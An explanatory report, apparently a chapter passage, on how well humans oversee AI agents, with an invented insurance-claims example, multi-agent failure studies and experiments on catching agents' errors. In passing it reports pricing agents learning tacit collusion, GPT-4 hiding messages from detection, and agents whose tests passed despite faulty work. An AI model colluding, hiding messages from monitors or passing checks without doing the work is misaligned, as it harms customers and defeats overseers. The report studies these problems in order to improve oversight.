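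Auditing the steps an agent took can reveal faults that don't show in the result. The laboratory team discovered this way that one fly had stood in for the group, which they would have missed by checking only the final numbers. But an audit comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, and the records are long and scattered. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to explain itself instead, because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong. Tests can also miss faults. The agent that used one fly had passed its test, yet some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

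Few people seem to do this kind of audit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of the software practitioners surveyed said they check the result after the agent finishes. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing what agents do. An insurer that checks whether payments look reasonable is also checking results, and it could pay the right amount for the wrong reason many times before the faulty reasoning caused a problem.

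### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February study also shows how supervision changes with practice. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users, with around 10 sessions, to around 9% among more experienced users.

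Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, users focus their supervision where it is more useful as they gain experience.

The other reading is that users grow complacent. After seeing hundreds of harmless actions, they may stop checking and interrupt only when a problem is obvious. Without permission requests, interrupting is the main way to stop a bad action, so the interruption rate could rise even if people were stopping fewer bad actions in total. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

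Like an insurer's override rate, the interruption rate can't decide between these readings, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. The following invented figures fit Anthropic's percentages, assuming that every interruption was justified:

| Per 100 turns | Needed a person | Interrupted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced users, if supervision improved | 10 | 9 | 1 |
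| Experienced users, if they became complacent | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The third row could arise if experienced users take on harder tasks, which Anthropic gives as a possible reason for the higher rate. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The heaviest users may also have been unusual from the start. The study covered people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

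Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both this decrease and the increase in interruptions by customers as encouraging, and it may be right about both. But if an increase and a decrease can both be encouraging, how often people intervene is a poor measure of oversight.

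In Anthropic's later analysis of 400,000 sessions, users with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Giving an agent more room is evidently compatible with competence. However, the analysis rated users' expertise in the subject, not their experience with the tool, and "verified" means there was evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation. Work could meet all of these criteria and still contain a silent error, one that produces no visible sign.

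Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026 fits Anthropic's interpretation less well. They checked whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by reviewing risky actions more closely or using more safeguards, and found no sign that they did. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action they tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110 tests. The correlations were modest, and the developers were volunteers describing their own habits. Also, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so approving actions without close review doesn't prove that they had stopped supervising.

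Newer usage figures will be harder to compare with February's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Since 14 August, an automated check has replaced the user's approval by default in new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. A session without manual approvals therefore no longer shows that the user chose to trust the agent.

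None of this transfers easily to insurance. Anthropic notes that people can test software and compare versions before release, whereas in other fields checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Nothing exposes a wrongly refused claim as clearly as a failure to run exposes a faulty program. To tell better supervision from complacency, someone would have to examine uninterrupted sessions from both groups and count the errors each group let through. Anthropic can't inspect its customers' sessions by hand because of privacy, but an insurer could review its own closed claims this way.

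## What changes when AI agents interact with one another?

An insurer can test and approve each of its AI agents and still know little about how they behave together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives two reasons. Interaction can change how often an agent's existing faults occur, and it can produce new faults that no agent has alone.

### Seven agents in a row

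Suppose seven agents work on each claim in sequence, as in one claims system at Allianz, and each does its part correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and a single error spoils the result, the share of claims that come out right is:

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.932, or about 93%

With 1,000 claims a day, each agent makes about ten mistakes, which its overseer may find acceptable. But together, those mistakes give about 68 customers a wrong result each day, a total that none of the people who approved the individual agents agreed to.

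Errors in a real chain are rarely independent, because each agent works with what the earlier ones produced. In the kitchen-floor claim, the coverage agent drafts its refusal from a summary that omits the date when the flat was occupied again. The fraud agent flags the report of a leak in an apparently empty flat as suspicious and raises the risk score, and the refusal letter cites both findings. A handler who opens the file sees a refusal that looks well supported, although both findings rest on the same omission. The coverage agent would also pass an individual test, because it applied the right clause to the facts it had.

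Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. If each of the six later agents read the customer's message and had an independent 30% chance of noticing the missing date, at least one would notice in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.7⁶). If all six read only the summary, the chance is zero, because the date isn't in it. An overseer should therefore ask which agents went back to the original documents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) reports a small experiment on this kind of decay. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, and answered the questions from the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone who checked only one rewrite might well accept its loss, which averaged roughly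 6%.

The models were old, and a request for a funny version invites changes, so the rate is a poor guide to current claims agents. But no agent, however capable, can reliably restore a fact that an earlier agent dropped if it sees only the latest version. Instructions can lose details in the same way when agents delegate tasks down a chain. For example, a manager might ask for claims to be decided quickly and refused only when the policy excludes them, and the orchestrator might pass on only the request for speed.

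### Breakdowns between cooperating agents

Cemri and Pan (2025) studied how often multi-agent systems fail and why. They collected 1,642 traces, the step-by-step records of runs, from seven popular frameworks. They developed a taxonomy of failures by closely reading 150 traces, then used a language model to apply it at scale. The systems they examined failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups, shown here with invented examples from a claims department.

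| Group | Share of failures | What goes wrong | How it might look in a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | Agents repeat steps, ignore the specification or don't recognise that a task is finished | The customer gets three requests for the same photograph |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | Agents withhold information, ignore each other's input or fail to ask for clarification | The coverage agent never asks whether the flat was still empty in March |
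| Verification | About 24% | Agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or wrongly | The final check confirms that the letter cites a clause, but not that the clause applies |

In one reported case, an agent working with a phone app had information about the kind of username the login required but didn't pass it on. The supervising agent didn't request it, and the login kept failing. Better instructions to either agent might have prevented this, but testing each agent alone could easily have missed the problem.

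Redesigning ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, helped but not enough. The more successful of two changes raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks from 25% to about 41%. Its checks were also shallow. For example, they could pass a chess program because the code compiled, without confirming that it followed the rules of chess.

These research systems ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their failure rates may not match those of an insurer's system today. The list of 14 failure types is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that 63% of those failures belonged to types with no counterpart on the list. That figure depends on how the researchers matched the two sets of types, and they acknowledge that the older list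 draws finer distinctions about coordination. Still, an insurer that used the 14 types as a complete checklist would probably miss many failures.

An overseer may also get no signal that anything went wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error, which makes it difficult to tell which agent caused the fault. AI judges given the same final answers also disagreed about the cause.

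People reading the records have trouble too. *MASIF* (2026) used an AI judge to look for what it calls implicit failures in 1,828 traces, many of them from Cemri and Pan's collection. In 165 runs of Magentic-One, the five-agent system whose long log appeared earlier, the judge found 383 such failures, or more than two per run. Two people then independently audited 45 traces from the full set and found 21 failures that the judge had missed. Only five of the 21 were found by both. A single careful reader will probably miss some of the failures in a multi-agent log.

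One obvious remedy is to use fewer agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as several, or better, at much lower cost. It also cites evidence that agents debating an answer can suppress a correct minority view, so a discussion among the claims agents might not recover the missing date. One advantage of splitting the work for oversight is that an insurer can withhold payment rights from the agent that reads customers' messages. But the insurer should be able to name such an advantage for each agent it adds, because every handover is another place to lose information.

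### Miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. For example, an intake agent might write 3 April as 03/04, and a coverage agent might read it as 4 March. Both formats are common, and either agent would work well with a partner that used the same one.

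In their driving experiment, the researchers trained one model to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, following a US convention, and another to move left, following an Indian one. Untrained versions of the model failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The result was close to inevitable because the researchers chose conventions that clash. But each model had learned its own country's rule, so testing either one against that rule would not have revealed the problem.

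*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that they could have made better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose the customer has one insurer for the building and another for its contents, and each insurer's agent argues that the other policy covers a kitchen floor. If the agents exchange demands for documents until each firm has spent more than the 450 euros at stake, both firms would have done better to split the bill. Yet each firm's overseer sees an agent diligently protecting the company's money.

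Models can also exhaust a resource they share. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which 15 language models managed common resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Restaurant tables could be overused in a similar way. An assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for the user, but if thousands of assistants did it, restaurants would be fully booked while many of their tables sat empty.

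### Prices that rise without an agreement

Cooperation between agents is sometimes the problem. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems *collusion*. The standard case is a market in which sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Sellers can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages.

Two hypothetical insurers sell the same home policy. Each earns 10 a month if both charge a high premium and 6 if both charge a low one. An insurer that undercuts the other earns 14 that month, a gain of 4. But if its rival responds with two months of low premiums, it earns 4 less in each of those months than it would have at the high premium, so undercutting costs it 4 overall. A pricing algorithm that tries different prices and keeps the profitable ones can learn to charge the high premium, even though nobody told it to collude.

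*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) found that pricing algorithms in simulated markets consistently learned, by trial and error, to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the higher price.

There is also some evidence from real markets, which are more complex than simulated ones. Many German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report a study which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude, but this is an inference from prices, since nobody observed the algorithms' strategies directly.

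Language models seem to need much less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions could substantially affect how far prices rose above that level. Later experiments have examined agents that divide markets among themselves, and *Colosseum* (2026) offers a method for auditing collusion within teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate.

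An overseer at either insurer would find this hard to detect. She can read the pricing agent's instructions and find nothing improper, and its results will look good because margins have risen. Reading messages between agents may not be enough either. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed a hidden message inside ordinary text without detection 26% of the time. Detecting tacit collusion requires both firms' prices and an estimate of what prices would have been under competition, so in practice the task probably falls to a regulator. Hammond and colleagues point out that even then, existing law may not cover collusion that no person intended.

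### Many firms, one model

Firms can also make the same mistake at once because they have bought the same model. Suppose ten insurers receive a new type of tenancy document, and each one's model has a 5% chance of systematically misreading it. If the ten models are unrelated, the chance that all ten insurers are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. The average number of insurers in error is 0.5 in both cases, so testing one company's error rate can't show whether the insurers' errors are independent or shared.

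An error shared by several insurers' agents is harder to notice and to escape. An overseer who compares her firm's refusal rate with the industry's will find nothing unusual, because every other insurer is refusing the same claims. A customer who switches insurers may encounter the same mistake. Within one firm, a second agent built on the same model may repeat the first one's misreading when it reviews the file.

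Insurers also sell cover to businesses that use AI agents. The trade publication PYMNTS describes an accumulation risk, in which one failure in a shared model, cloud service or piece of agent software could lead to thousands of claims from otherwise unrelated companies. Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being largely independent, and a common model weakens that assumption.

Hammond and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. An insurer can introduce updates gradually on its own. If it sends 5% of its claims through a new version for two weeks and compares the results with the old version's, a new fault will affect far fewer customers. But no insurer can measure the variety of models across its industry unless someone records which firms use which models.

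### The crash of 6 May 2010

An early example of automated systems causing harm together, while each followed its own rules, occurred in the US stock market on May 6, 2010. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it and reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the trouble occurred in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

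At 2.32 that afternoon, one firm started a program to sell a large number of E-Minis as protection for its investments. Every minute, the program sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought these contracts for about nine minutes, then sold aggressively for the next three. Their selling increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth with one another.

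A hypothetical example shows the fault in the program's rule. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then swap the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived. Its designers had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but that afternoon it was partly a sign that the market was in trouble.

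An overseer at the selling firm would have seen a program keeping to its set rate, and an overseer at a trading firm would have seen software getting rid of a risky position. Neither could have seen the loop between the two programs from their own screen. According to the *New York Times* report that Drum (2010) quotes, the investigators found no manipulation, only one firm abruptly protecting its investments.

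At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. The official report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), concludes that a pause can give participants time to reassess their strategies and give algorithms time to reset.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, so this pause probably did more to interrupt the programs than to inform people. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC later approved longer halts. Under the June 2010 rules, trading would stop for five minutes in any stock covered by the new scheme whose price had moved 10% within the previous five minutes. In that time, a person can at least look at the orders, stop a program or telephone another firm.

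The pause broke the loop in one place, but it did not correct the program or protect every connected market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a second shortage of buyers, this one in individual shares, began at about the same time. The original program kept selling until 2.51, by which time the market was rising. The pause's great advantage was that nobody had to understand what was happening before trading stopped.

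### What an overseer of many agents needs

An overseer responsible for a whole multi-agent system needs information and powers that she would not get by supervising its agents one at a time. The first is a delegation record, which should show who assigned each task, what the task was, which documents went with it and what authority the receiving agent had. With it, a handler could trace the refusal of the kitchen-floor claim back through the coverage agent to the intake summary, then find other claims that relied on similar summaries. The record should include the customer's original message, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that exchanges between planning, executing and checking agents can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

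Authority should also not grow as work passes down the chain. If the intake agent is not allowed to make payments, it should not be able to get one made by asking the payment agent. The payment agent therefore has to check who originally authorised the request, not just whether it came from a colleague's system.

That check requires each agent to have its own identity, linked to its model version, its permissions and a person accountable for it. If all seven agents share one login, the log can show that "the claims system" changed a date but not which agent did it. The model version matters because an overseer who discovers one faulty summary will want to find every claim the same version handled.

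Limits have to apply to totals as well as to single actions. A payment agent that may send at most 500 euros at a time can still send a million euros in 2,000 payments. A daily limit for the whole system would stop it much earlier. Messages need limits too, because agents can react to one another indefinitely. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept responding to each other in 2011 until both offered a biology textbook for 24 million dollars. A maximum price, or a limit on the number of price changes per day, would have ended the exchange even if no one had noticed the pattern.

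An overseer must also know which agents can communicate with each other. For example, if two claims agents can leave notes for each other in a shared file, a record of formal handovers will not include those notes.

Finally, the system needs automatic pauses with sensible triggers. An insurer might hold all outgoing payments if the total in one hour reaches five times its usual level, or hold all refusals if their share suddenly doubles. A storm could trigger the first rule by causing a surge of legitimate claims, and the pause would then delay money for people with damaged roofs. The insurer could reduce this harm by releasing small emergency payments during a pause and having someone on duty to review the rest, since without a reviewer the pause only postpones the same actions.

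More monitoring doesn't always improve oversight. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy for detecting such failures early, cautions that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system appear more trustworthy. An insurer can test its controls by planting a false date in a sample claim and checking whether any person or system stops it before the letter goes out.

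### Agents from other firms

All of these controls are easier to build when one company owns every agent, which is becoming less likely in insurance. In October 2026, Insurance Business reported a warning from an executive at Guardian Life, a US insurer, that AI agents were already calling insurers (*AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, 2026). The following month, *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that Guardian would use agents from the software company Sierra for about a million calls a year about dental benefits, as well as for payments and claim checks. Some of those calls could have an AI agent at both ends.

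Suppliers are preparing for similar traffic. Guidewire sells software that many insurers use to run their policies and claims. Its chief executive, Mike Rosenbaum, says the company is starting to think of AI agents as "first-party consumers" of its platform (Hughes, 2026, *Guidewire eyes AI agents as consumers of platform*). These plans and warnings come from companies with an interest in the subject, and they don't show how common such contacts are or how often they go wrong.

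Suppose the customer's agent calls about the kitchen floor and tells the insurer's agent that the flat was empty over the winter. The insurer can't inspect the calling agent's instructions or test it in advance, and may not know whether the customer authorised the call. The insurer's log contains what the calling agent said, but the customer's message about being at home in March is in her records, so neither party can find the error from its own records alone.

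An insurer could refuse to deal with such agents, but it would turn away customers who use one because they struggle with forms or telephone calls. A more practical rule is to verify the agent's authority, give both sides the same claim number and a copy of the exchange, and ask the customer directly to confirm any fact that might lead to a refusal. Limits on repeated requests would also help, because an agent can ask every insurer for a new quote every night at almost no cost to its user.

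The customer is in a weaker position than the insurer, which can employ people to read logs and set limits. She may have only an app and a message that her claim is settled. If her agent accepts 300 euros when the policy entitles her to 450, the insurer's overseer sees an agreed claim and has little reason to look further.

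## How often do people catch the errors of AI agents?

Researchers measure how many errors people miss by planting an error, or choosing tasks with known answers, and counting how many people notice. Three groups did this with AI agents in 2026, and in their main results people caught from about one in seven errors to a little over half. The participants were testers, programmers and technology workers, and none was making a decision about another person. Experiments on hiring, lending and medicine provide some evidence about such decisions.

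### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments and published it in August 2026 along with the switch to automated checks in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where the agent regularly asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, one of these requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

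Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's block rate stayed steady.

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to work out the full result:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
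|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the software check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too. The testers might have done better if they had seen only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test this.

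Anthropic sells Claude Code, and these results support a decision it had already made about the product. Anthropic does not report how often the check or the testers blocked harmless commands in the experiment. This omission is serious because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful.

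The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. But like a low override rate, this could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of those the agent presents for approval. People evidently do push back when the agent asks about its whole approach, although a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, because the user may prefer another method or have changed their mind.

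Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These people were working on their own projects, which partly answers the objection to the experiment. But they weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and users who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

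### Errors behind a passing test

Anyone who reads a dangerous command carefully has a fair chance of recognising it, but a silent error takes more work to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it contained an error that the tests did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

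Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Few of the failures came from a complete lack of checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each case:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contained a silent error | 71 |
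| The participant checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| The participant recognised the error | 30 |
| The participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected two more errors by other routes, which makes 28.

Participants most often missed errors because they checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge of 100 and a refund of 100 would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code.

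Similarly, a claims handler might reread the refusal of the kitchen-floor claim, confirm that the policy contains the clause and check the customer's name, but none of these checks can reveal that the flat was occupied again by March.

Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped. Advanced programmers corrected 57% of the silent errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though the advanced group had only seven people and the beginner group six. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in insurance, a reviewer who knows policies well would correct more errors than one who knows the software well.

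Participants also improved, catching 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds but recognised the errors more often in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said this made them suspect a trap, so the second-round figure may be higher than it would be in ordinary work. Practice could also explain some of the gain.

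Visible failures may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught almost the same share of silent errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). A handler who has just returned an absurd letter might therefore read the next file closely and the one after it less closely, but confirming this would take a much larger experiment.

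### Judging a finished answer

Many overseers see an agent's work only when it is complete. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of oversight in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web for its user and displays its steps with explanations and screenshots.

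In the first experiment, participants ran tasks themselves and could intervene. Adding a pizza to an online order went wrong in only one of nine attempts, but working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in 10 of 12. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

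The second experiment compared three shorter ways to present a run: a flowchart of the steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display had a different set of tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

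Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the kitchen-floor refusal would look reasonable too, because it would show every step in the right order without showing that the date was missing.

In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record of the run and compared this new display with Magentic-UI's original one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9%) with the original display and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

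The published averages show that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, so the redesign did not increase the number of errors people caught in this small sample. Both of the extra correct judgments with the new display came from right answers that people had rejected with the old one.

Participants who correctly identified an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the old one, though even this gain is uncertain with so few people. The researchers had also prepared the checklists and highlights by hand, which a working system would have to do automatically and perhaps less well. Participants could use the web freely, so many redid the task themselves, which a handler with 30 seconds per refusal could not do. Redoing the task may have reduced the difference between the displays.

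### Confidence after a missed error

The people who missed errors in these experiments were often quite sure of themselves, so they had less reason to ask a colleague for help. In the programming study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent error remained. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had corrected the error and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results between the rounds didn't noticeably improve the match between confidence and success.

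The redesigned display in the agent study made this problem worse. Participants who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 3.64 on a seven-point scale with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. The new display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even when the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

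An insurer could easily misread such a result. After it introduces a clearer screen, its claims handlers may truthfully report that they work faster and feel more certain, but that doesn't show whether they catch more wrongful refusals. To find out, the insurer has to test them on cases it already knows were wrongly refused.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful. They averaged 3.49 out of 5 for missed silent errors and 4.14 for corrected ones. Sixteen people corrected one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they corrected. The ratings showed when someone had been more careful than usual, but not which participants were more careful than others. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though part of that gap is probably the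 time it took to fix the error.

### Overruling the system for the wrong reasons

In most of the experiments with agents, people accepted too much. People can also reject a system's advice and still fail to correct its faults, as happened in a hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account, and the European Data Protection Supervisor also describes the experiment.

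The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers within a time limit and to decide how much of a loan to pay back in a game with real money. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. The professionals' pay depended on how a person they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third received recommendations from an AI system that used gender and nationality, and a third received them from one that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the first that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

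The professionals followed the two systems equally, but neither very much. Even when a system rated one candidate two grades above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

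The advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With advice from the discriminatory system, which was strongly biased towards men, they favoured men, and Italian candidates also lost out. The system that ignored gender and nationality removed the gender difference but not the nationality bias. Professionals departed from the advice partly to suit their own preferences about whom to choose.

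Frequent overrides can therefore leave a system's bias in place. The experiment does not provide a catch rate, because no single recommendation counted as an error. The payments were also only a few euros. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) nevertheless concludes from it that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems fair for this kind of oversight, in which each person saw one pair of candidates at a time. Someone who reviewed all the choices together could have spotted the pattern much more easily.

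Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions in pathology, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The 7% is not comparable with the miss rates above because it covers only errors that people would probably not have made without the AI. An overseer can also miss an AI's error because they would have got the case wrong anyway.

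Whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether someone would commit another crime. Studies in which experts did tasks resembling their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. This suggests that Anthropic's paid testers did worse than committed professionals would. Professionals might still miss agents' errors, however, because the experts in those studies were not approving long series of an agent's actions.

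### Whether adding a person improves the result

A catch rate leaves out the harm people do when they overturn something correct. Overall performance reflects both that harm and the errors people catch. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people, AI systems and the two together, all published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision.

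People who made the final decision with help from AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average conceals a difference that is important for oversight. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

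| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, so the bird identifiers overruled it at the right times. If this hypothesis is correct, then once an insurer's AI agent becomes better than the average claims handler at ordinary claims, that handler may make its results worse by overruling it at the wrong times.

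Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, and found nearly the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results tended to be better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other features of those experiments.

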